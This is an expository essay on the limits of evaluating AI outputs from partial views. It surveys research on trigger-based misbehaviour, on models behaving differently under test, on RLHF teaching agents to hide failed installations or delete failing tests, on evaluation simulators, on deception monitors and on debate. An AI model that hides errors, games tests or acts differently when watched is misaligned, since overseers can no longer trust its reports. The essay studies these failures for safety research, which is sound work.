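A more serious objection is that some outputs are wrong in any setting. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In such cases, every situation in the same-view set has a negative verdict, so an evaluator can reject the output from the transcript alone.

Few other proposed exceptions hold up as well. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example when a reader pointed out that consent is part of the context, which the model doesn't have. Their remaining example, memorised copyrighted text, seems to have the same weakness, because a publisher may ask a model to reproduce a book that the publisher owns. Harmful software isn't an exception either, since the package that Mythos 5 published would have hurt nobody inside a sealed range.

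For outputs like these, "almost any setting" is a claim about probabilities and harms. An evaluator may be right to reject a working cyberweapon even though some people who ask for one are defenders with a sealed laboratory, because one mistaken approval could do far more harm than many mistaken refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor reason similarly about sexual images. A developer that refuses to generate any nudity will refuse some legitimate requests, and they think that tradeoff is acceptable, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

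Even a long list of outputs that are always unacceptable would only help an evaluator decide what to reject. A phishing email would not be on the list, because the same words are harmless when a colleague sends them, but the evaluator still could not safely approve it.

### Missing context and untested behaviour

An evaluator can also miss a danger because the dangerous output never came up in testing, which is a different problem from missing context. Suppose a self-driving car performs well in tests that include almost no snow, and the buyer lives where it snows all winter. A recording of any winter drive would show the snow and the skid, so a viewer could judge that drive correctly from the recording alone, but the testers never made one. More tests could fill that gap. With the payroll servers, the evaluator already has the relevant log and still can't tell an exercise from a break-in,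 because even a thousand more copies of the log would not show who owns the server.

The snow example comes from *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint by Vishal Srivastava from February 2026. It considers a model that behaves safely except when its input contains some trigger. Let ε be the chance of meeting the trigger in one test, δ the chance of meeting it in one real use, and L the difference in average harm between inputs with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator runs m random tests and then estimates how much harm the model will do in real use. Whatever method the evaluator uses, for at least one of two models, one safe and one with the trigger, its average error will be at least:

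(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

The last factor is the chance that all m tests miss the trigger. When that happens, the dangerous model gives the same answers as the safe one, so the evaluator has to make the same estimate for both.

If a trigger appears in 1 test in 10,000, the chance that it appears in none of 1,000 tests is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%, and the bound is about 0.226 × δL. If the trigger appears in a fifth of real uses and always turns a harmless answer into a fully harmful one, δL is 0.2 and the average error is at least 4.5 percentage points.

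That figure is rather generous to the evaluator. In this example, the safe model does no harm and the dangerous one does harm in 20% of uses. After 1,000 clean tests, an evaluator minimizes its worst-case average error by estimating a harm rate of about 9.5%. This is 9.5 percentage points too high for the safe model and gives the same average error for the dangerous one. The evaluator would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of meeting the trigger at least once.

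The result depends on several assumptions:

- The safe and dangerous models behave identically on every input without the trigger, and completely differently on inputs with it.
- The evaluator draws its tests at random and independently.
- It sees only the model's outputs, not its internal workings, and it has no data from real use.

Srivastava says that the bounds concern worst-case models built for the proof, and do not imply that ordinary trained models behave like this. The random draws also matter a great deal. For testers who choose each test in light of earlier answers, as real testers often do, Srivastava proves a much weaker bound, (εL/4) × (1 − mε). With the same numbers it is about 0.00002, which is negligible. To show that such testers could miss a trigger common in real use, he has to assume that whoever supplies the real inputs holds a cryptographic secret that the testers can't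 work out. Snow is not hidden in this way, because a tester who thought of it could drive the car in Norway.

The preprint also shows signs of haste, since a later proof about examining a model's internal workings breaks off partway through for a correction. The bound for random tests is easier to trust because it has a short proof by a standard statistical method.

A model that can tell a test from real use can behave differently in each. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that good behaviour in a limited set of tests can't show whether such a model always behaves well or does so only when tested. To show that a model of the second kind is possible, he trained a small Llama model to comply when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to behave differently when the signal was only implicit. Because he trained it to do this, the result is not evidence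 that other models do.

Anthropic's cyber evaluations had both problems. Context was missing, because someone reading a log might not have known that a target was real. The prompts also described everything as a simulation, so the tests were not designed to show how Claude treats a system it knows belongs to someone else. In a properly sealed range, Opus 4.7 could have completed every exercise without anyone learning that it would continue after recognising a real company's systems.

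## What happens when a system is trained on verdicts from a partial view

An evaluator that approved the herbal-remedy answer from the transcript alone was wrong 3% of the time, but that figure holds only while the mix of situations stays the same. If a developer rewards a system for outputs that the evaluator approves, the system learns to produce whatever gets approved, which changes the mix.

Suppose a coding agent gets 1,000 faulty programs to repair, and the evaluator sees only its final test report. The agent can repair 600 of them. With the other 400, it admits failure 380 times and deletes the failing tests 20 times, which also produces a clean report. The evaluator approves all 620 clean reports, of which 20 (about 3%) are false. After training that rewards approval, the agent deletes the tests in all 400 cases. Now 40% of the 1,000 clean reports are false, although each looks the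 same as the clean reports from before training.

All the situations in a same-view set earn the same reward, so the reward itself doesn't favour fake repairs over real ones. But the agent earns more reward by reaching the approved view more often, and deleting tests works even on programs it can't repair. Training makes the bad members of a same-view set more common when they are easier to reach than the good ones. If real repairs were always easier, the same training would do little harm.

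Researchers have seen this kind of error in practice. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for one holding it, so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. In a 2024 experiment that Lang and Forré also cite, a language model convinced a simulated evaluator that it had completed a checklist by secretly altering a file.

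### How good the behaviour looks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often works by fitting a reward function to people's choices between pairs of behaviours, then training the system to score highly on it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what such training favours when people see only part of what the system does. Their model has three main ingredients:

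- A *state* describes everything that matters at one moment, such as what an agent has installed on a computer. A run s is a sequence of states, and its *return* G(s) is its true value to the evaluator.
- The *observation kernel* gives the probability of each observation in each state. If it is deterministic, a run s always produces the same observations, O(s), and all the runs that produce them form a same-view set.
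- The evaluator's *belief* B(s′ | o) is the probability it gives to run s′ after observing o.

The evaluator can't value the run itself, so it averages over the runs that it thinks may have occurred:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

When it compares two runs, it usually picks the one with the higher average, and does so more reliably as the gap grows. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. Its true value, J(π), is the average of G over the runs it produces. J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the same runs and measures how good the behaviour looks.

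Standard RLHF treats each choice as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that, with deterministic observations and unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours whichever policy has the highest J_obs. They acknowledge that real people don't choose as consistently as the proof assumes, and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad.

### A failed installation

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers. It can then stop, try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the drivers, with normal logging, or try it with a command that suppresses error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working CUDA another 10. In the version with numbers, a failed attempt loses the agent 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides it.

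Suppose the log confirms the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA. Either the agent stopped there, which is worth 1, or it hid a failure, which is worth 1 − 6 = −5. An evaluator that thinks these are equally likely gives the silent log their average, −2. A log with an error message is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding the failure therefore raises the run's score from −4 to −2, even though it lowers the run's actual value from −4 to −5.

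The table applies the formulas to two cases. In case 1, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a silent log hides a failure. In case 2, CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log hides a failure.

| Policy | Case 1: true value | Case 1: how it looks | Case 2: true value | Case 2: how it looks |
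|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the agent should try CUDA and log any errors, but RLHF trains it to hide them if the evaluator thinks the probability that a silent log conceals a failure is below 5/6. Even an evaluator that expects four out of five silent logs to conceal a failure would train the agent to conceal failures. Lang and colleagues also trained simple agents on a simulated evaluator's choices, and the agents' behaviour switched exactly at the predicted threshold.

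Once the agent in case 1 has learned to hide errors, it always tries CUDA, so every silent log hides a failure. The evaluator still assumes a 50% chance of failure. If it knew that failure was certain, it would value a silent log at −5, below the −4 for an open failure, and the agent would no longer gain by hiding errors. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows exactly which policy it is watching and reasons perfectly. They call these conditions unrealistic, but the result is a good reason to investigate a fresh sample of silent logs after each round of training instead of relying on old error rates.

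Making the evaluator more suspicious doesn't always solve the problem. In case 2, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but stopping leaves a silent log, which a suspicious evaluator rates very poorly. RLHF therefore teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator rates a visible failure higher. When the installation has a 10% chance of success, no level of suspicion makes the evaluator rate stopping highest. Even an evaluator with no suspicion would value stopping at 1, less than hiding errors at 2.

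### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

To define what went wrong in the two cases, Lang and colleagues measure how far the evaluator overestimates or underestimates each run:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Let Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π) be the averages of these errors under a policy. Compared with a reference policy, a policy shows:

- *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimate Ē⁺ is higher and it looks better (higher J_obs)
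- *overjustification* if its average underestimate Ē⁻ is lower and its true value J is lower

In case 1, hiding errors raises the average overestimate from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation. In case 2, the pointless installation removes an underestimate of 5.4 but lowers the true value from 1 to −2.5, which is overjustification. A doctoral student overjustifies by spending an entire weekly meeting on last week's work. The supervisor learns more about that work, but the two have no time left to plan the next step.

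The main theorem assumes deterministic observations. It also assumes that some policy π* has the highest true value without looking best, and that another policy, π_obs, looks best without having the highest true value. Relative to π*, π_obs must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is that how good a policy looks equals its true value plus the overestimate minus the underestimate:

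J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π)

π_obs looks better than π* but is worth less, so Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be higher for π_obs. This means that either Ē⁺ is higher or Ē⁻ is lower than for π*. If Ē⁺ is higher, this is deceptive inflation, because π_obs also looks better. If Ē⁻ is lower, this is overjustification, because π_obs is also worth less.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restate the result as an inequality in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. A worse policy can look best only if it gains at least as much from the evaluator's errors as it loses in true value. In case 1, hiding errors gains 1.5 points from the evaluator's errors and loses 0.5 in true value.

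Under the theorem, a partial view doesn't always corrupt training. In case 1, an evaluator with more than 5/6 suspicion would teach the agent to log its errors, and the best-looking policy would also be the best one. "Deceptive" here doesn't imply a plan to mislead, since an agent that suppresses errors out of habit inflates its performance just as much.

The model also leaves out some ways to mislead an evaluator. Observations depend only on the state of the computer, so the agent can't just say that CUDA is working, as a chatbot could. The model also ends with the run, whereas Liang and colleagues counted what shoppers did after the conversation as well.

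### Correcting for what the evaluator believes

Developers who knew the evaluator's beliefs could account for them when fitting the reward function. This could work because the training software has access to the full states, even though the evaluator doesn't. Once the software has estimated how much the evaluator dislikes hidden failures, it can penalise each one, including those the evaluator never notices.

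The correction succeeds in a second example, in which an agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a Python library. Normal logging reports only errors, so a silent log could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent skipped it. Feedback on the other logs is enough to work out the value of skipping, and the evaluator's rating of the silent log then reveals the value of a successful install that logs nothing. Lang and colleagues tested two levels of trust, and at both, standard RLHF learned the wrong policy while the corrected version learned the right one.

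In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the evaluator's feedback reveals only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the evaluator considers both kinds equally likely, it makes the same choices when each is worth 10 as when success with normal logging is worth 0 and success with suppression is worth 20. An agent trained on the second set of values would learn to suppress errors, and no amount of feedback could rule that set out.

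Lang and colleagues give a general formula for what remains unknown. Let the matrix **B** contain the evaluator's beliefs, and let **Γ** turn rewards for single states into returns for whole runs. Even unlimited feedback fixes the return function only up to a constant and any element of this set, which they call the *ambiguity*:

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ**

The feedback leaves undetermined any change to the returns that some set of state rewards could produce (im **Γ**) and that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes (ker **B**). Lowering the return for one kind of CUDA success by 10 and raising it for the other by 10 is such a change. If zero is the only such change, the feedback determines the returns up to a constant.

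Lang and colleagues tested standard RLHF and a corrected version on four cases, two with CUDA and two with NumPy. Standard RLHF failed in all four. The corrected version succeeded in three, but in case 1 it still taught the agent to hide errors. They attribute its success in case 2, despite the ambiguity, to luck. They also construct an example in which a return function that fits all the feedback leads to worse behaviour than standard RLHF.

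If there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred returns. But nobody can write down the probability a person assigns to every possible run of a complicated system. Lang and Forré therefore model beliefs about a limited set of features, such as the extent to which the ball was grasped. If developers know that a person thought the hand was holding the ball, they can attribute the praise to grasping rather than hovering.

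In this version, the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across observations to separate the features. If every video that seemed to show a grasp also seemed to show a smooth movement, praise could be for either. Lang and Forré call a model without ambiguity *complete*. They also prove that developers can use a complete model without knowing the evaluator's exact list of features, provided it can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true model allows. They suggest adapting large AI models to supply a suitable list, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

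### Asking the system what it knows

An agent that has hidden a failed installation may have the information the evaluator lacks, so the evaluator could ask it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to train a capable AI system to report what it knows, including things its developers can't check.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a fact *latent* for someone who can't observe it directly. In one of their examples, an AI reads weather reports with temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and developers ask it whether the sun was shining. Sunshine affects the measurements, so the AI may be able to infer the answer. The developers have only the same measurements, so they can't base their feedback on whether the sun really shone.

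Another example concerns an AI that judges whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, and every label happens to be right. The AI could learn to answer whether the code is correct, or it could learn to predict the engineer's label. Either rule would score perfectly in training. But if code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, an honest AI would report the flaw, while an AI that predicts the engineer's label would call the code correct.

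Friedl and colleagues call an AI of the second kind an *evaluation simulator*. It answers with the evaluator's best guess, whereas an honest AI answers with its own. The two AIs are twin cases because they produce the same transcript throughout training, so developers who read only that transcript can't tell which one they have.

### Predictable mistakes

An evaluator's mistake in training is *learnable* if the AI's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. Theorem 5.1 shows that if the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable AI is dishonest and is an evaluation simulator. An AI is robustly capable if it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward however the circumstances change.

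Suppose the engineer often overlooks a certain memory error. The AI is almost sure that a program contains this error but predicts an 80% chance that the engineer will pass it. Answering "correct" earns the reward 80% of the time and "incorrect" only 20%, so an AI that maximises reward gives an answer it doesn't believe. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If the engineer mislabels one program in 20 by chance, the true answer still earns the reward 95% of the time.

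The proof uses an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The AI therefore knows the likely truth as well as the likely label. The result covers almost all environments with a single decision and a single reward, provided that the best policy depends on the circumstances and the answer affects only the reward. It doesn't cover the CUDA agent, whose actions change what the evaluator sees.

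The proof also has a small gap. It relies on a result that covers only questions whose answers the AI can work out with certainty, but the theorem doesn't state that restriction. The gap looks repairable, because an AI with an accurate model could still work out which answer was more likely.

Real evaluators surely make predictable mistakes, such as accepting a confident false claim about a television. But real training doesn't produce perfect reward maximisers. An AI that earned slightly less than the maximum reward could still be honest, and the theorem doesn't determine how much less an honest AI would earn or how often training would produce one.

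### Flawless feedback and an indifferent training method

Removing the evaluator's mistakes from training doesn't guarantee honesty either. Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable AIs, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest AI. The proof shows that rewarding the truth and rewarding agreement with the evaluator favour the same policies in training but different ones where the evaluator is wrong.

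Friedl and colleagues define a method as indifferent between two AIs if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. "May produce" has no probability attached, so the theorem is compatible with a simulator in one training run out of a million or in nearly all of them, and it also allows an honest AI. Much of the conclusion is already in the assumption that the method is indifferent. The proof adds that the simulator is always among the AIs with perfect training scores.

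The abstract makes a broader claim, that no feedback-based method that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI. But such a method can still be biased towards some of the programs that fit the data, and then the theorem's assumption fails. The title makes an even stronger claim. The theorem establishes the important result that perfect training scores are not enough to prove honesty, but it leaves open whether other evidence or a bias in training could prove it.

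### Evidence and biases that could favour honesty

Developers could add cases in which they know the truth and an ordinary evaluator wouldn't. For example, they could plant subtle bugs in programs and label the programs correctly, so that an AI that simulated an engineer reading the code would miss the bugs and lose reward. But an AI that simulated the developers, who know where the planted bugs are, would keep its reward and could still pass a dangerous bug that nobody had planted or noticed. Such cases make a simulator's errors rarer, but they rule out simulators completely only if the evaluator is right in every situation that could arise.

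Evidence from inside an AI could separate an honest AI from a simulator even when both give the same answers. If a reliable probe showed that an AI represented a program as faulty while answering "correct", developers could reject that AI, so their method would no longer treat the two alike. The probe would have to distinguish the AI's beliefs from its predictions of what the engineer will write, which the training data did not do.

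Li and colleagues instead add a monitor that reads the agent's full run and looks for deception. A separate verifier checks each accusation and, if it is correct, rewards the monitor and penalises the agent. Li and colleagues prove that the agent will be honest in every stable outcome of this game if the verifier is accurate enough and the penalties outweigh the gains from deceiving the evaluator. In role-playing tasks with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, they report a 26.0% improvement in preventing deception over the strongest alternative. But the guarantee covers only deception that leaves evidence in the run, so the monitor would catch a deleted test but not a break-in that looks the same as an exercise.

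A built-in bias is harder to assess. A preference for simple programs might favour honesty, because a simulator has to model the engineer as well as understand code. It might also favour the simulator, if predicting whether an engineer will pass a program is easier than finding out whether it works. Indifference depends on what the developers know, so a helpful bias gives them no assurance until they have good reason to think it exists.

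*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues for one such bias. Its proposed system estimates how probable statements are, and training never rewards the system for approval or for the effects of its answers. The training data also separate what people claim from what is true, so the system has to estimate one probability for "the engineer called this code correct" and another for "this code is correct".

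Bengio and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous system. One assumption is that dangerous systems are rare among the possible ones, because a dangerous system would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. This seems plausible when the errors are separate, but it is less reassuring about an evaluation simulator, whose errors could all follow from the single rule of predicting what people would say. Protection against simulators therefore depends mostly on separating claims from facts. Bengio and colleagues specify what that step must achieve but don't yet have a complete algorithm for it.

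## Giving the evaluator more information or a narrower question

A coding agent that deletes failing tests earns reward because the evaluator reads only the final report. The developer could give the evaluator more information by letting it rerun the original tests, or could still show it only the report and ask for a judgment that the report supports, such as "acceptable if nobody has changed the tests". Both approaches also work for facts about users and deployment settings, though both can fail.

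### Asking the user

The simplest way to find out whether someone has bulimia is to ask. If users reply accurately and the questions cover every fact that affects the verdict, a sound and complete evaluator is possible. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a few questions can help a lot.

Inaccurate replies weaken the guarantee. Suppose 1,000 people ask about fasting, 50 of them have an eating disorder, and 30 of those 50 admit it when asked. The other 20 are among the 970 people who say no, so about 2.1% of that group has an eating disorder, compared with 5% of everyone who asked. The evaluator will make fewer mistakes, but it still can't soundly approve the answer for people who say no.

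A question is worth asking only if some reply would change the evaluator's decision. Asking whether users are left-handed would split the same-view set in two, but both halves would contain the same mix of verdicts. Even useful questions take time and annoy some people. Many healthy adults, for example, would resent being asked about their mental health before every routine conversation.

### Stored histories and privacy

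A stored history can contain facts that the user had no reason to repeat, as the donated ChatGPT histories did. If the history is accurate, current and complete enough, it can settle the verdict without further questions.

Giving the evaluator a user's history reduces that user's privacy. The user in Brazil who told ChatGPT about childhood abuse may not want a stranger to read about it while grading advice on family relationships. To protect the few people whose history changes the verdict, a company would have to keep and search everyone's history, and any of it could leak.

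The evaluator rarely needs the whole history. A separate program could hold the medical file and give the evaluator only a yes-or-no flag for whether fasting would be risky for this user. If accurate, that flag distinguishes the two fasters as well as the full file would. But the program then has to assess the risk, which is most of the evaluator's job. The flag is also still medical information, and if a chatbot suddenly declines to discuss fasting, anyone looking at the screen may guess why.

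### Records of the deployment setting

For the two payroll servers, it would be useful to have records of who owns each address, which tests the owner agreed to, and what outside connections the network has. An evaluator can then check a log against a list of approved addresses. These records usually expose less about individuals than a medical history does, and an operator can collect them once and use them for thousands of runs.

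Giving an evaluator a wrong record can be worse than giving it none. The prompts in Anthropic's cyber evaluations described a simulation, so an evaluator that trusted them would have approved real intrusions. A log of traffic leaving the network would have been better evidence, because it records what the machines did rather than what somebody thought they could do.

### Two debaters and a judge

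Adding records can leave the evaluator with more material than it can read, so someone has to choose what it looks at. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving that job to two AI systems that argue against each other. Both answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out what the other left out.

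In one example, Alice and Bob debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought about passports and now has one small fact to check. Irving and colleagues base their hopes on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but say only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting.

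They also worked out what debate could achieve in theory. Replace the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The questions that H can settle then depend on how much help it gets:

- If H answers question q alone, it can settle the problems in the class P.
- If one system supplies a proof x for H to check, the condition for "yes" is ∃x H(q, x), which gives the class NP.
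- If Alice supplies x and Bob may reply with any y, the condition is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), and each further turn adds another quantifier.
- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could check every number in that range, so Alice must also say how many primes lie in each half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob picks that half. They repeat this with the half he picked. After 100 halvings a single number remains, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

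The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues call it an analogy. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the step from PSPACE to human supervision as tempting and argues that research should focus on learning. That seems right, because a perfect strategy doesn't help if training doesn't produce it.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

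Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns choosing pixels to reveal, four or six in total, and could not fake them.

The researchers had trained the judge on randomly chosen pixels. The table compares its accuracy on random pixels with how often the honest debater won.

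| Pixels | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Most of the gain with four pixels came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. The honest debater could then choose pixels that ruled out only that digit instead of all nine wrong ones. The debaters were search programs with full access to the judge, not trained systems, so the experiment tested nearly ideal play.

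The remaining errors were often 5s that the judge took for 8s and 4s that it took for 9s. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest debater who knew the digit was a 5 could not disprove an 8 by revealing an empty spot where an 8 has a line.

### Arguments too tangled to check

A dishonest debater can split a simple claim into parts so difficult that neither side can find the false one. The honest debater may know that the argument is flawed and still lose because it can't show where. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it has appeared in experiments.

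*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate to prevent obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until the question is simple enough for the judge. If Alice makes an argument that neither of them can work through, she can't find a clear mistake in Bob's low probabilities, and Bob wins.

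Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win if she can split her claim into solvable subclaims in a *stable* way, meaning that small changes in their probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers, even when her argument is unstable. The method therefore favours soundness over completeness, since it rejects a correct argument if every version Alice can find is unstable. A revision dated July 2026 corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

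*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of exposing a false subclaim. If Alice instead says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn her argument, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The paper's rules let Bob win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to such mistakes.

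The debate then repeats on the paper that Bob chose. If he has a one in four chance of success at each of three levels, he catches a false claim in at least 1 of 64 runs on average. About 190 runs give him a 95% chance of catching it at least once, whereas the full tree of subclaims has 99³ (970,299) endpoints. Honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. Li, Xun and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can consult but not analyse.

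### Debates in front of people and models

Some of debate's early successes came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. In several experiments, debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't, and debate beat *consultancy*, in which one system argues for an answer without an opponent. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

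In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning, but less accurate as consultants arguing without an opponent got more persuasive.

Elasky and colleagues tested debate on programming problems and visual puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a second agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Debate beat consultancy in three of five combinations of models. In those three, F1 averaged over correct and incorrect solutions was 7 to 16 points higher, and judges approved incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

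In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference in any combination, so almost all of the gain came from one independent critique. The judge could already see the problem and the solution, so these gains come from skill.

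In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on little-known developments in science and technology. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The researchers deliberately included about as many people with false beliefs about the general topic as with true ones, which helps to explain the low starting point.

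Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. Debate may be more useful in training than these figures suggest. Carro and colleagues credit *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) with the first evidence that training through debate reduces *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward without doing the task properly. They also cite work in which debaters learned to exploit the judge.

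### Facts that neither debater can prove

Debate can bring in a fact from outside the transcript if the judge can check it. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater has written a large change to a program and the other claims it contains a bug. They narrow their disagreement to one library function. The first debater cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number, without reading the rest of the code.

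But as Irving and colleagues acknowledge, two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody ever reveals the coin. The fasters present the same problem. A debater's reward depends only on the judge's decision, and its possible moves are the things it can say or show. If neither debater can show anything for the user with bulimia that it couldn't also show for the healthy user, both cases are the same game. The best strategies therefore give "safe" the same chance of winning in both cases, although it is correct in only one.

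The theorems rule out this problem by definition. Brown-Cohen et al. and Li, Xun et al. both represent human judgment as a function from the text of a question to "yes" or "no". The correct answer to the original question also depends only on its text, so two questions with the same text can't have different correct answers. The guarantees apply only if the question contains every fact that decides the answer or identifies something the judge can inspect.

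Economists have studied when people with private information will reveal it. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods on a scale from 1 to 10, and buyers assume that silent sellers are average. Above-average sellers show their proof, which lowers the average among the silent ones. The best of those then have a reason to show theirs, and so on until only the worst stay silent. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarises this classic result by saying that scepticism toward silence forces full revelation.

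The same reasoning can help a judge. If a debater with access to complete prescription records argues that a remedy is dangerous but shows no prescription, the judge can infer that the user has none. The other debater doesn't have to prove that the user takes nothing. Lipman and Seppi, in *Partial Provability in Communication Games*, study settings such as trials and lobbying, where some unambiguous proof can reveal information even though the people involved have reasons to lie.

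Undiagnosed bulimia leaves no such record, and a healthy person has no certificate proving they don't have it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) calls evidence *partially verifiable* if one type of person can always imitate another. A user with bulimia can give every reply that a healthy user would, so a judge learns little when no debater produces a diagnosis.

A judge with access to the facts may learn too much. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can end in the right verdict without limiting what else the judge learns. To win an argument about fasting, a debater might read out a user's entire psychiatric history when one line would be enough.

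### Approval with conditions attached

If the evaluator can't obtain a fact, it can make its approval conditional on that fact. For example, it might judge an agent's attack on a payroll server "acceptable if the user is an adult and the target is a test machine".

Software engineers use *assume-guarantee reasoning* to check large programs in a similar way. They prove that a component M has a property G provided that its surroundings satisfy an assumption A. They then prove separately that the surroundings, N, satisfy A:

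⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ N ⟨A⟩, therefore ⟨true⟩ M ∥ N ⟨G⟩

Here ⟨true⟩ means that no assumption is needed, and M ∥ N means M and N running together. For example, a payment program might assume that all the amounts it receives are positive. The program that reads the customer's order must then guarantee that they are.

For an AI output, let A be the set of situations that meet the conditions. A conditional approval is sound if:

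∀w ∈ W: (e(v(w)) = "approve if A" and w ∈ A) → w ∈ P

The real payroll server and the test machine still share a same-view set, but only the test machine is in A. The evaluator can therefore give this approval even though it can't tell the two apart. The condition stays attached to the approval, so someone who knows which machine it is can check whether the condition holds.

The chance of approving something unacceptable is then no greater than the chance that at least one condition fails. If 1% of the approved outputs go to children whom the age check missed and 0.5% target live machines listed as test machines, at most 1.5% of the approved outputs can be unacceptable. This limit holds even if the two kinds of failure tend to occur together.

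A conditional approval guarantees nothing about the actual case unless someone checks its conditions. "Acceptable if it does no harm" is a sound approval for any output under a harm standard, but it is useless because checking the condition means doing the whole evaluation again.

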